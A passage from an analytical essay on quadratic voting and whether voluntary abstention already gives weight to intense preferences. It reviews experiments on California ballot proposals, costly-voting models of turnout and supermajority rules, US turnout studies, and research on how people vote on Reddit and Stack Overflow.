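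Real voters may also misjudge their chance of being pivotal. Posner and Weyl reply that this does no harm if everyone makes roughly the same mistake.

### Four California proposals

Casella and Sanchez tested quadratic voting on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about four proposals being prepared for the state's November ballot. One would allow bilingual classes in public schools, and another would make police report undocumented immigrants who committed an infraction. A third would lengthen the wait for teachers' tenure, and the fourth would require public votes on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

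Respondents said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals according to importance. Some then filled in the simplified quadratic ballot described earlier, while others used storable votes, with one extra vote each. To give the choices some consequence, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposal that passed. After they removed unusable responses, the quadratic sample had 313 people and the storable-votes sample had 306.

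In both samples, every proposal had the same result under the new rule as under the one-vote rule. The closest vote was on the immigration proposal, which lost 136 to 130 in the quadratic sample when each person had one vote, and 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

One set of results from each sample could not show how often the rules would disagree. Casella and Sanchez therefore created 10,000 artificial electorates from each sample by drawing respondents at random, sometimes including the same person more than once. They ran all four votes in each electorate under four assumptions about behavior, ranging from the ballots people had actually cast to the ballots they should cast according to theory. The table gives averages across the four assumptions. Its welfare score is 0 per cent if coin tosses decide the proposals and 100 per cent if the side with more points wins every proposal.

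| | Quadratic sample | Storable-votes sample |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a minority won at least one proposal | 30% | 35% |
| Welfare score under the one-vote rule | 94% | 71% |
| Welfare score under the new rule | 98% | 85% |
| Share of runs with a minority win in which welfare fell | 31% | 11% |

Using the ballots people actually cast, quadratic voting captured 64 per cent of the welfare that the one-vote rule missed, and storable votes captured 29 per cent. But among runs with a minority win, welfare fell in 36 per cent under quadratic voting and 28 per cent under storable votes.

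The two columns are hard to compare because the one-vote rule already did much better in the quadratic sample. Casella and Sanchez also combined the samples, simulating behavior because nobody had used both ballots. In the combined samples, the average score was 97 per cent for quadratic voting, 94 per cent for storable votes and 89 per cent for the one-vote rule. Minorities won at least once in 34 per cent of quadratic runs and 18 per cent of storable-votes runs. Welfare fell in 13 and 14 per cent of those runs respectively. None of the differences in average welfare was statistically significant in the separate or the combined samples.

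The study gives modest support to the claim that quadratic voting lets minorities win without lowering welfare on average. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a large majority has weak preferences. The immigration proposal was almost tied, so a small change in the electorate or the voting rule could reverse the result, and many of the minority wins probably occurred on that proposal. The welfare measure also gave everyone the same 100 points, so it could not reflect differences in how much each person had at stake overall.

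The simplified ballot may also have affected the results. Casella and Sanchez (2019) acknowledge in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, an earlier version of the study, that the ballot made people give equal weight to every proposal they voted on, which ordinary quadratic voting does not do. Quadratic voting did better in the simulations when everyone also had a regular vote on each proposal, because this offset respondents' tendency to concentrate their votes.

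### Whether quadratic ballots measure strength of feeling

Quadratic voting can protect an intense minority only if people's ballots reflect how much they care. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing quadratic surveys with Likert scales, which are rating scales that run from strong opposition to strong support.

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, asked Americans about ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and gun background checks. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point rating scale, a quadratic ballot with 100 credits, or both in turn. About 1,050 to 1,100 people completed each version. Compared with people using the rating scale, those using only the quadratic ballot spent about 30 seconds longer voting and changed their answers five times on average instead of once.

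Fewer people also gave strong answers on nearly everything when they used the quadratic ballot. Quarfoot and colleagues counted an answer as strong if it was at either end of the rating scale or used at least three quadratic votes. Among people who completed both surveys, 13.1 per cent gave strong answers about eight or more policies on the rating scale, and 7.2 per cent did on the quadratic ballot.

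To see whether people with strong answers were also more willing to act, the researchers let people tick the issues on which they wanted information about how to influence policy. Strong supporters of a policy ticked that issue 42.3 per cent of the time after the rating scale and 42.8 per cent after the quadratic ballot. But the quadratic ballot made finer distinctions among strong supporters. Those who cast four or more votes for a policy were more likely to tick the issue than those who cast three, while the rating scale put them all in one category.

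This evidence is encouraging but limited. Ticking a box takes little effort, and the quadratic ballot offered 21 possible answers, compared with seven on the rating scale. Collective Decision Engines, a company that Posner and Weyl co-founded to commercialize quadratic voting, designed both surveys. Respondents also liked the quadratic version slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the other version. Some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they truly felt.

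Quarfoot and colleagues found that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue. They suspect that some people spent leftover credits on single votes on issues where they had meant to stay neutral. In a binding ballot, this would add votes from people who hardly care, whose influence quadratic voting is supposed to limit. The researchers suggest allowing fractional votes or letting people save unused credits.

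In *I Can Show What I Really Like*, Cheng and colleagues (2021) studied surveys that set priorities when resources are limited. They used a more demanding test, the donation experiment mentioned earlier, in which people divided real money among causes. When respondents had enough credits, quadratic voting results matched the donations more closely than ratings did.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) compared an ordinary Likert survey with a quadratic survey and with a Likert survey with an added question about how important each issue was to the respondent. Both alternatives were better than the ordinary survey at identifying people who cared enough to act on their opinions. A question about importance may therefore be enough for a survey. In a binding vote, people would have a reason to call everything important, and a fixed budget would limit that.

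Recent theoretical work supports the general case for collecting information about how strongly voters feel. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) analyzes elections in which voters rank the options and can mark some preferences as strong. It shows that a voting rule can be much less efficient if it ignores these marks, even when marking is optional. But optional marks do not improve the best worst-case guarantee for a rule that makes no random choices. The winner can still be up to three times as bad for voters as the best option, because voters might not mark any preferences as strong.

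### When votes cost money

Quadratic pricing does not fully remove the advantage of the rich when votes cost money. Posner and Weyl reply that the rich are often on both sides of an issue, and that their payments go back to everyone.

They also calculate that the Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi could have bought only 50,000 votes with €2.5 billion, about half his fortune. Those votes would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the total in the latest Italian general election. The comparison assumes that other people buy about one vote each. If each person instead bought the tiny fraction of a vote that is optimal in theory for a large electorate, 50,000 votes could decide the result.

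Posner and Weyl also argue that the rich could not use quadratic voting to take money from the poor. Their example is a plan to take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1 per cent. Each winner would pay at most $49, enough for seven votes. The 50 losers for each winner could each buy half a vote for 25 cents, making 25 votes in total. But a loser would pay 25 cents to save a dollar only if that half vote had at least a one in four chance of deciding the matter. Under the usual formula the two sides would tie, since their total stakes are equal, and any cost of running the plan would make it lose.

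The objection is stronger when a decision gives people something other than money and the rich and poor disagree about it. Suppose that the 10 opponents in the community of 100 are rich, and that a dollar matters a quarter as much to them as to the other 90. Each opponent's $1,200 stake then represents as much welfare as $300 would for a majority member. Measured that way, the minority has $3,000 at stake and the majority $9,000, yet the minority wins by 120 votes to 90.

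Posner and Weyl answer that the rich already buy influence through lobbying and campaign spending, and that quadratic voting would at least pay the poor for it. Critics can accept that comparison and still object to a rule that openly sells influence over public decisions. Posner and Weyl see no general moral objection to buying votes, since investors already buy them along with company shares. For people still unconvinced, they suggest using voice credits or setting prices as a share of each voter's income.

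### Whether strong feeling deserves more weight

Voice credits do not satisfy critics who think people should have an equal say however strongly they feel. These critics see voting as partly a way for equals to settle disagreements, and they think a person who cares less still has a claim to an equal part in the decision. Supporters can reply that everyone has the same budget and chooses where to use it. This preserves equality across the whole ballot, though not on each question.

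A related worry is that if same-sex couples have a right to marry, it should not depend on how many votes they can afford. Posner and Weyl admit that quadratic voting would not have stopped Proposition 8 if gay and lesbian Californians had been too few or too poor, or if the ban's supporters had cared enough. They reply that any right needs political support before a government will enforce it, and that intense minorities would find that support more easily under quadratic voting than under majority rule. This argument is about which system is likely to protect more people, and it does not show that a right should yield when enough people strongly oppose it.

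Intense minorities can also oppress others. Posner and Weyl cite the clause of the US Constitution that gave slave states extra seats in Congress as an example of protecting an intense minority interest. Enslaved people had the most at stake in slavery but could not vote, so quadratic voting would have counted the intensity of slaveholders' preferences and not theirs. Even when everyone can vote, quadratic voting gives a strong wish to control other people's lives the same weight as an equally strong wish to be left alone.

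Moral convictions create a further difficulty. Posner and Weyl argue that most supporters of Proposition 8 had little at stake because same-sex marriages did not directly affect them. But quadratic voting gives the same number of votes to a person who would lose the right to marry and a person who pays the same amount to see their religious beliefs written into law. Kendall and Carey's tired dinner guest wanted something for himself, but when people vote on what is right for everyone, the strength of their votes may reflect confidence or zeal more than anything they stand to gain or lose.

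Refusing to compare strength of feeling also has a drawback. Casella and Sanchez note that without some comparison between people, economists cannot rigorously discuss inequality either. They endorse Robert Dahl's practical view that "we must guess intelligently about such things."

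## The case that abstention already removes indifferent voters

Supporters of quadratic voting want it to help a passionate minority against what Posner calls an "indifferent majority". The objection is that an indifferent majority mostly doesn't vote unless required to. On a site with thousands of posts, readers scroll past the ones they don't care about, so a post's votes come mainly from readers who do care. The main theory of quadratic voting does not settle the matter because, as Kaplow and Kominers note, it assumes that everyone votes.

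John Hart Ely, whom Manski quotes on who bothers to vote, called it a "bromide" to say that democracy is blind to strength of preference, and answered that "it quite plainly is not". A comment on the forum LessWrong contains the reasoning behind this view, although it was written to explain quadratic voting, not to attack it. The comment appears under *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, a post proposing the method for choosing the forum's best writing. It says that voting takes time, attention and energy as well as credits, and can harm the reputation of people with odd views. People keep voting as long as the benefit outweighs these burdens. By the same reasoning, people who hardly care will not vote even in an ordinary election, because voting already takes time and effort.

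On a busy forum, attention also works somewhat like a budget of voice credits. A reader with half an hour cannot study every thread and will probably open the few that seem most important. Each vote counts once, however much the voter cares, but a group's turnout can reflect how much its members care. If 2 per cent of one side votes and 20 per cent of the other does, the average member of the second side has ten times as much influence on the count.

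### A model in which voting takes effort

*No Midcost Democracy* (Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada, 2025) traces the economic theory of voting costs back at least to William Riker and Peter Ordeshook in 1968. In 1984, John Ledyard developed the theory into a model of elections in which people weigh their cost of voting against their chance of changing the result. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) uses a general version of this model to examine when the one-vote rule produces the utilitarian outcome.

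In their model, two options compete and a coin toss settles a tie. Each person knows their own stake and their own cost of voting, which might depend on their job or how far they live from the polls. They know only how stakes and costs are distributed among everyone else. Costs are unrelated to stakes and to which side a person supports. A person votes if

cost of voting < stake × chance that the vote is pivotal

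A reader of Landsburg's post on quadratic voting also said that he would probably not vote if victory or defeat seemed certain.

Suppose the costs of voting are spread evenly between 0 and 12, in the same units as stakes, and a vote has a 1 in 100 chance of being pivotal. A person whose stake is 1 will vote if their cost is below 0.01, as it is for one person in 1,200. A person whose stake is 12 will vote if their cost is below 0.12, as it is for one in 100. Turnout is therefore proportional to the stake. In a community of 100,000 with the same proportions as the community of 100, the 90,000 majority members cast about 75 votes and the 10,000 minority members cast about 100. This matches the ratio of their total stakes, 90 to 120.

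### The underdog effect

That calculation gave both sides the same chance of casting a pivotal vote, but the chances usually differ. A vote for the majority's option matters if the others are tied or if that option is one vote behind. A vote for the minority's option matters if the others are tied or if the majority's option is one vote ahead. If the majority's option is likely to get fewer votes, it is more likely to be one behind than one ahead, so an extra vote for it is more likely to matter. Krishna and Morgan call this an underdog effect. With evenly spread costs, the full relation is

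votes for A ÷ votes for B = (total stake behind A ÷ total stake behind B) × (chance that a vote for A is pivotal ÷ chance that a vote for B is pivotal)

where the votes are the numbers expected before the election.

Krishna and Morgan use this relation to prove that the side with more at stake always gets more expected votes. If option A had the larger total stake but fewer expected votes, the ratio of stakes would be above 1. A vote for A would be more likely to be pivotal because A is the underdog, so the ratio of chances would also be above 1. The product of these two ratios would then be above 1, which contradicts a ratio of votes below 1. Equal votes are impossible too, because the two chances would be equal and the product would still be above 1, while the ratio of votes would be exactly 1.

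The underdog effect narrows but cannot reverse the lead of the side with more at stake. Real voters may not respond this way to being behind. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (2024), an experiment on turnout, found that departures from the theory raised the majority's welfare and lowered the minority's.

### Why the result needs a large electorate

The side with more expected votes can still lose. The next table gives approximate solutions to Krishna and Morgan's equations for communities in which 90 per cent of members have a stake of 1 and 10 per cent have an opposing stake of 12. Costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 12, and the number of members varies randomly around the average.

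| Average number of members | Expected votes from the majority | Expected votes from the minority | Chance that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 109 | 91% |
| 10 million | 345 | 418 | Over 99% |

In the smallest community, the minority has a third more at stake but wins only slightly more than half the time, while in the largest it almost always wins. Making voting easier has the same effect as adding members, as long as some people on both sides still stay home. If voting took each person a hundredth as much effort, a community of 100,000 would have the vote totals in the last row.

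Fewer than 800 of the 10 million people vote. Krishna and Morgan prove that as the electorate grows, the number of voters keeps rising but their share of the electorate shrinks towards zero. If the share stayed fixed, one vote would have almost no chance of mattering in a huge electorate, and people would stop voting. The number keeps rising because, if it levelled off, each voter would keep a real chance of deciding the result, and more people would join them.

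This fall in turnout lets Krishna and Morgan extend the result to other distributions of cost. When a vote is very unlikely to be pivotal, only people with costs close to zero take part. The theorem therefore only needs to assume that, below a low enough level, the share of people with costs under any given amount is roughly proportional to that amount. Many distributions that differ widely at higher costs meet this condition. Turnout then becomes proportional to stakes in a large electorate, as it is when costs are evenly spread. Krishna and Morgan also show that random variation in turnout becomes small compared with the expected lead, so the side with more at stake wins with probability approaching 1.

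They give the example of an electorate in which 90 per cent favor one candidate and 10 per cent favor the other, but the 10 per cent care more than nine times as much. The minority's candidate wins under the one-vote rule, because the minority votes at more than nine times the majority's rate. Supporters of quadratic voting use almost the same case to argue against the one-vote rule.

### What a two-thirds rule does to turnout

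A two-thirds rule makes no difference to the community of 100 when everyone votes, but a large difference when voting is voluntary. Suppose a coin toss settles an exact two-to-one split and the other votes are close to that ratio. One more vote in favor turns a defeat into a tie if the others stand at 19 to 10, and a tie into a victory if they stand at 20 to 10. In either case, it raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

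One more vote against also makes a tie at 20 to 9 and breaks one at 20 to 10. But at 19 to 9, it reverses the result outright, which one more vote in favor can never do. The proposal is passing with 19 of 28 votes, just over two-thirds, and one more vote against makes it fail with 19 of 29. That change is worth a whole win. Since these counts are about equally likely, a vote against is worth about twice as much as a vote in favor, so opponents turn out at twice the rate of supporters with the same stake.

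The supporters thus need twice as many votes as the opponents but get only half as many votes per unit of stake, so they need four times the opponents' total stake to win. Krishna and Morgan show that the weight on the protected side is always the square of the required vote ratio. A three-quarters rule, which requires three votes to one, therefore gives opponents nine times the weight.

In a large community with the same proportions as the community of 100, the proposal would pass only if each opponent had a stake below 2.25. It would fail if each opponent had a stake of 5, even though supporters would have 90 at stake for every 50 among opponents. A community that adds a supermajority rule to protect an intense minority may therefore be adding to the protection that turnout already provides.

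Krishna and Morgan conclude that simple majority is the only such rule that reliably picks the utilitarian outcome. Faravelli and Man (2020) qualify this in *Generalized majority rules*. They find that if the organizers already know how support divides between the options, a range of thresholds achieves the same welfare as simple majority in the limit, though simple majority doesn't require that knowledge. Faravelli and Man also find that as the population grows, every voting rule eventually does worse than choosing the expected majority's option without a vote.

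### When turnout gives the wrong answer

In the published version of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow stakes, voting costs and electorate size to vary more widely than earlier work did. They show that a large election almost certainly produces the utilitarian outcome if the distributions of all three meet certain conditions, but may not if they don't.

In the 2012 model, whether the result holds depends mostly on how many people have very low voting costs. The next table compares three cases for the community of 100. Each case counts the majority's votes as 90 units and leaves out the underdog effect, which would narrow the margins without changing the winner.

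| Share of people with costs below a small amount c | Effect on turnout of a stake four times as large | Minority's votes if each has a stake of 12 | Minority's votes if each has a stake of 5 | Side with more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to √c | Twice the turnout | 35 | 22 | Majority both times |
| Proportional to c | 4 times the turnout | 120 | 50 | Minority at 12, majority at 5 |
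| Proportional to c² | 16 times the turnout | 1,440 | 250 | Minority both times |

The minority's totals match those from cubic, squared and V^1.5 prices when people bought votes. When low levels of effort are equally common among voters, turnout makes influence proportional to stake, as the squared price does for purchases. But organizers can choose the price of a vote, and they can only partly control how much time and trouble voting takes. In the first row, a great many people can vote with almost no effort, and the mild majority wins even when the minority has more at stake. In the last row, almost nobody can vote that easily, and the intense minority wins even when it has less at stake.

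Costs may also differ between the two sides. Parents of small children may want a park more than anyone else and find it hardest to get to the meeting. If the minority's costs ran from 0 to 24 and the majority's from 0 to 12, the minority's turnout would halve. Its total stake of 120 would then produce only as many votes as a stake of 60, so the minority would lose to the majority, whose total stake is 90.

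Gersbach and colleagues model a vote in which everyone has the same stake and the same voting cost, which cannot fall to zero. Some people always vote, and the rest vote only if their vote might matter. At intermediate costs, the two sides can be equally likely to win, even though one has more supporters and therefore more at stake. In that equilibrium, the optional voters on both sides vote some of the time, so the benefit of voting must equal its cost for all of them. A vote must then have the same chance of being pivotal on either side, which requires the two options to have equal expected votes. The larger side loses its advantage because its members leave the voting to one another. At high or negligible costs, the majority wins in every equilibrium. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) also finds a sharp threshold, below which the majority's candidate is almost certain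 to win and above which the two candidates are equally likely to win.

Another difficulty arises when people do not know how many others are on each side, because each person then treats their own view as a hint that others share it. Krishna and Morgan show that the side with the larger expected stake still gets more votes on average, but the ratio of votes approaches only the square root of the ratio of stakes. In one of their examples, A's supporters have an average stake of 1 and B's have an average stake of 4, and the share of people who support A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. In a large electorate, B's supporters turn out at only twice the rate of A's.

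Turnout in this example depends on what people expect, so it cannot adjust to the actual division of opinion. Suppose that 75 per cent of people support A. They have 75 units at stake, against 100 for B's supporters, but A wins by about three votes to two. Whenever A's share is between two-thirds and four-fifths, an ambivalent majority defeats an intense minority with more at stake, even though everyone is free to abstain. Krishna and Morgan prove that the utilitarian option is almost certain to win only as uncertainty about the division shrinks towards zero.

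Even when turnout picks the right side, people have spent effort that benefits nobody else. *Efficient Voting with Penalties* (Kwiek, 2017) compares a fixed burden on each voter with other wasteful ways of showing strong feeling, such as the repeated ballots of a papal conclave, where the side more willing to wait may get its way. It finds that these procedures can produce more welfare than simple majority but are generally not the best available. If members' stakes are likely to be similar, the gain from learning who cares more is too small to justify the waste, and fixing everyone's voting weight in advance is better. When people buy quadratic votes with money, by contrast, the payments are returned to them in equal shares.

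### People who are unsure

People with a lot at stake may also abstain because they do not know which option is better. In 1996 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a poorly informed person can do better by abstaining, even when voting is free, because that person's vote may matter mainly when it overrules people who know more. They called this the swing voter's curse.

Suppose the members of a committee all want to choose the better of two tools. One member knows which it is, another has a guess that is 55 per cent likely to be right, and nobody else votes. If the second member abstains, the committee chooses correctly. If the second member votes, there is a 45 per cent chance that the two votes cancel out, and a coin toss to break the tie picks the wrong tool half the time. The extra vote therefore raises the chance of a mistake from zero to 22.5 per cent. It can never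 help, because it changes nothing when the two members agree.

Abstaining is not always clearly right. *Aggregating information by voting* describes the dilemma of someone with a tentative opinion, who can either withhold their judgment from the electorate or add it to the judgments of people who know more. Many weak opinions can be valuable together. If 91 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single expert who is right 80 per cent of the time.

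Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Voluntary voting*, find that people sort themselves well into voters and abstainers in a model where everyone wants the same thing but has different information. Compulsory voting can give a person a strategic reason to vote against their own best guess. When people can abstain, those who vote always have reason to vote sincerely. If voting takes no effort, voluntary voting produces higher welfare than compulsory voting. If it takes effort, a large electorate still chooses the correct candidate, and voluntary voting is again better because fewer people have to make that effort.

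This supports letting unsure people abstain, but only when they share the interests of those who vote. In the earlier example, the 90 members of the unsure majority would either all gain 10 each or all lose 10 each, while 10 opponents would each lose 12. If the majority abstains, the opponents win. That is the right outcome if the proposal would harm the majority, but if it would help them, the community gives up a net gain of 780. The opponents are voting on their own losses, so their votes contain no information about whether the proposal would help the majority. Eleven of the 90 could outvote the opponents on behalf of the rest, but only if they first learned that the proposal would help them.

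### Mild preferences and nearly free votes

The objection is most convincing for people who are completely indifferent. They have no reason to make even the smallest effort to vote, so all of them stay away, and the utilitarian total loses nothing. This assumes that the rules ignore people who express no preference. In 2025, contributors to OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, discussed a hypothetical motion with 4 votes for, 2 against and 4 neutral, which would fail under the rule they were considering. Lang, in *[vote] Update OpenWrt rules*, suggested calling the neutral option "don't care". Where neutral votes raise the number needed to pass, indifferent people can still block a decision.

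Abstention removes only some mild supporters. Krishna and Morgan prove that people with any positive stake have some chance of voting in every equilibrium, which is desirable when their combined stake is large. Another commenter under Landsburg's post valued the public's "meh" as a check on projects that appeal strongly to a few people, and worried that quadratic voting would weaken it. Abstention can weaken that check too. It works well if mild supporters drop out in the right proportion, which depends on how burdensome voting is.

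If voting costs nothing, everyone with a preference votes, and as Krishna and Morgan point out, the result is the same as under compulsory voting. Very low costs can have a similar effect in a small group, because an intense minority can't add votes once all its members have voted. Suppose that costs in the community of 100 range only from 0 to 0.12, and each minority member has a stake of 12. All 10 minority members vote. About 16 of the 90 majority members vote on average, which is enough for the majority to win more than nine times in ten, even though the minority has more at stake.

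Voting on a forum often takes little effort, since a reader who has already opened a post needs only one click. Each vote moves the post's score even if it doesn't decide the outcome, so the reward for voting does not disappear as more people take part. A reader with a slight opinion may find the click worthwhile, and a reader who cares twelve times as much can still click only once.

*Improving on the Karma System*, a LessWrong post proposing a different way to rate writing, describes voting there as very low-effort. It also relays an argument from the video maker Vihart that readers who skim and vote on everything can cast many times more votes than those who vote only after careful thought, and so have far more influence on which posts do well. A reader who votes on 200 posts a month casts 40 times as many votes as one who votes on five, and may care less about any of them. The score also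 hides some information about turnout, since a post with 50 votes up and 50 down can have the same score as one that readers ignored.

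## Whether the people who vote are the people who care

Optional voting can do the work of quadratic pricing only if people with larger stakes vote more often, roughly in proportion to those stakes. Krishna and Morgan's model produces this pattern because people in it vote only to change the result. Real people have other reasons to vote, and political scientists usually allow for them with a longer formula. A person votes if

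PB − C + D > 0

P and B are again the chance of being pivotal and the stake. C is the cost of voting, and D is the satisfaction from voting itself, such as the sense of having done one's duty. Riker and Ordeshook introduced D in 1968 to explain why so many people vote even though a single vote almost never changes the result.

*On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) collects estimates of how rarely a single vote decides an election. In the 2008 US presidential election, a vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of being pivotal. For a voter with a stake of $10,000, the expected benefit of voting (PB) was therefore about a sixtieth of a cent. For someone with 12 times as much at stake, it was a fifth of a cent, still far too little to justify a trip to the polls. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in a handful of states and less than 1 in a billion in others,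 but turnout varied far less.

Stakes can matter more in smaller elections. In state legislative races, the chance that one vote would decide the result was about 1 in 15,000, so the same $10,000 stake would make a vote worth 67 cents. Even so, in field experiments cited by Kaplow and Kominers, telling people a race was close had essentially no effect on whether they voted.

### Voting for its own sake

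Once many people vote because D exceeds C, those who vote to change the result have little effect on it. In a community of 10 million with the usual proportions, Krishna and Morgan's model gives the mild majority about 345 votes and the intense minority about 418. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people on each side enjoy voting enough to do it regardless. They add 90,000 votes for the majority and 10,000 for the minority. The majority then leads by about 80,000 votes, so nobody can expect to change the result, and the people who would have voted only to change it stay home.

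Kaplow and Kominers analyze the extreme case in which P is zero and people vote whenever D is greater than C. If C and D are unrelated to people's preferences, the voters are a representative sample of the community, however few they are, and the result is the same as if everyone had voted. In the community of 100, a turnout of 10 per cent would mean nine votes for the majority and one for the minority. Low turnout alone therefore does not show that the indifferent have stayed away and left the decision to those who care.

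If C and D are related to preferences, any result is possible. For example, the minority in the community of 100 would win with 70 per cent of the vote if D exceeded C for one in 30 of the majority and seven in 10 of the minority, since three majority members and seven minority members would vote. The margin would be the same whether each member of the minority had a stake of 12 or of 5.

Kaplow and Kominers also consider cases between these extremes. If voting takes people with the same preference nearly the same effort and gives them nearly the same satisfaction, each group votes or abstains as a whole. If effort and satisfaction vary widely for reasons unrelated to preference, turnout in every group approaches 50 per cent and the voters become representative. In one of their examples, total turnout falls as the voters become more representative, so higher turnout does not always represent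 the community better.

A defender of optional voting could reply that people who care more also get more satisfaction from voting. Kaplow and Kominers agree that this would restore some of the weight that turnout gives to strong preferences, but not all of it, because turnout may not stay proportional to stakes once the relevant voting costs are well above zero. Suppose that each person's satisfaction from voting equals their stake, and that 8 per cent of people have voting costs below 1, 40 per cent below 5 and 60 per cent below 12. The 90 majority members, with stakes of 1, cast about seven votes. The 10 minority members cast six if their stakes are 12 and four if their stakes are 5, so they lose either way. Many people with the smallest stakes don't vote, but turnout differs less and less between people with larger stakes.

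High turnout among the majority also limits a minority's chance of winning. If 70 per cent of the majority votes, the minority must make up more than 41 per cent of the community to win, even if all its members vote.

The people who care most may even get the least satisfaction from voting. Kaplow and Kominers cite the suggestion that people enjoy voting for candidates whose positions are close to their own. If both candidates are moderates, people with extreme and perhaps intense preferences would be less likely to vote. Other people vote because their friends do, or because someone will find out if they don't. When Switzerland introduced voting by mail, for instance, voting became easier but turnout hardly rose. One explanation is that people no longer felt the same pressure to be seen at the polls, especially in small communities.

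Decisions that take more effort can attract people who care about the wrong things. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a committee designing new laboratories. If the people most willing to serve care more about architecture than research, they may choose a beautiful building in which scientists rarely talk to each other. Everyone on the committee cares a great deal, but their interests differ from those of the people who will work there.

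### Evidence from American elections

In *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, Kawai, Toyama and Watanabe (2021) used data from the 2004 US presidential election to estimate how far turnout depends on strength of preference and how far on how easy it is to vote. They found that voluntary elections give extra weight to people with strong preferences, as the objection to quadratic voting predicts, but also to people who find voting easy. Young, low-income, less-educated and minority voters were underrepresented. All of these groups except the less educated tended to prefer Democrats, and they estimate that the Democrats would have won a majority of electoral votes if every eligible person had voted.

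This does not show that the wrong candidate won by utilitarian standards. Full turnout would have removed the advantage of people who found voting easy, but it would also have removed the extra influence that people who cared more had because they were more likely to vote.

*Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias* (Berry, Cox and Haile, 2026) studies elections to the US House of Representatives in 2016, 2018 and 2020. It combines more than 500 million records of whether registered voters voted with precinct-level election results. About 70 per cent of registered voters took part, and they were on average older, richer and more likely to be white than registered voters as a whole. Republicans made up 32.3 per cent of registered voters but 37.1 per cent of those who voted, while the Democratic share rose only from 38.7 to 39.6 per cent.

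Berry and his coauthors then estimated each group's preferences and voting costs. People with high costs tended to prefer Democrats, and so did people for whom voting was a close decision. This skewed the outcomes heavily towards Republicans compared with what majorities in the districts wanted. They estimated that the Democrats would have lost their House majorities in 2018 and 2020 if the states with more permissive voting rules had adopted restrictive ones. A change in the rules could therefore have changed who controlled the House without any change in how much voters cared about the result.

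The study cannot fully separate people who find voting difficult from people who care little. Its measure of cost is relative, so a weak preference or doubt that one's vote matters may look like a high cost. The data also leave out people who never registered, and a commercial supplier had to estimate party affiliation in states that don't record it. Still, both studies find that costs and preferences are related, whereas Krishna and Morgan's 2012 result assumes they are not.

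### When voting takes one click

On a forum, the effort of voting (C) is almost zero, and every vote changes the score, whether or not it breaks a tie. The satisfaction of voting (D) may include the pleasure of thanking the author.

Authors do respond to being thanked with upvotes. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 22,856 users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers randomly chose newly posted questions and gave them one or two anonymous upvotes. Within four weeks, 18.4 per cent of the people who received these upvotes had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3 per cent of those who did not. A reader may therefore have good reason to upvote a post to encourage its author, even without caring much where the post ranks.

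Clicks that take almost no effort also break a condition of the costly-voting theorem, which requires that hardly anyone can vote that easily. Suppose that turnout in the community of 100 is proportional to stakes, at 5 per cent for the majority and 60 per cent for a minority with stakes of 12. The minority wins on average by 6 votes to 4.5. If 5 per cent of the people on each side always vote because it takes them no effort, the majority wins by about 8.8 to 6.2. The majority takes the lead once these voters make up about 2 per cent of each side.

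On Reddit, a count of upvotes would include many people whom a count of comments would miss. The site is made up of topic communities, called subreddits, where users vote posts and comments up or down. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) asked Reddit users how likely they were to post various viewpoints and how likely they were to upvote them. Among viewpoints that the survey classed as congruent, users were likely to upvote 65.8 per cent of those they would not have posted. Some may have kept quiet because they feared criticism rather than because they cared little.

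Reading takes more effort than clicking, so it could still filter out people who don't care. This would work if people opened only the posts that mattered to them and voted only on posts they had opened. Records of Reddit activity suggest that people often vote without opening the post.

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record the activity of 309 registered Reddit users for a year in *Consumers and Curators*. The users voted on 41,540 posts, 73 per cent of them without first opening the post or its comments. Almost a third of the users opened the post or its comments before fewer than 20 per cent of their votes. Only about 17 per cent did so before at least 80 per cent of their votes.

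These users volunteered to install the extension, so they may not be typical. A headline is also sometimes enough to judge a joke or a familiar piece of news, and people might read more before voting on a forum of long essays. But the study undermines the assumption that people who vote on a post cared enough to spend time on it.

### Skimmers and careful readers

In the argument about skimmers, Vihart assumes that a small number of people cast most of the votes and read less carefully than everyone else. *Improving on the Karma System* adds that writers adapt to such voters by writing shorter, snappier posts that flatter readers' existing views.

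There is good evidence that a few people cast most of the votes. *Cura* (2023), which describes a system for selecting posts on social media, analyzed nearly two million votes by Reddit users who had chosen to make their voting records public. The most active 10 per cent of users cast 86 per cent of the votes, about 55 times as many per person as the rest. In the study by Glenski and colleagues, about half of the users voted in less than 1 per cent of their recorded interactions with the site.

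Frequent voters have far more influence than other people, but the study by Glenski and colleagues gives little reason to think that they are unusually careless. The researchers expected frequent voters to be more likely to vote without looking at the post, but found no significant relationship. The number of votes a person cast accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how often they voted without looking. Infrequent voters also often voted on posts they had not opened.

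People's votes may change when they browse for a long time. Among users who usually had long sessions, the posts they upvoted late in a session gained less support afterwards than those they upvoted early. Tiredness is one possible explanation, but the study was not designed to establish the cause.

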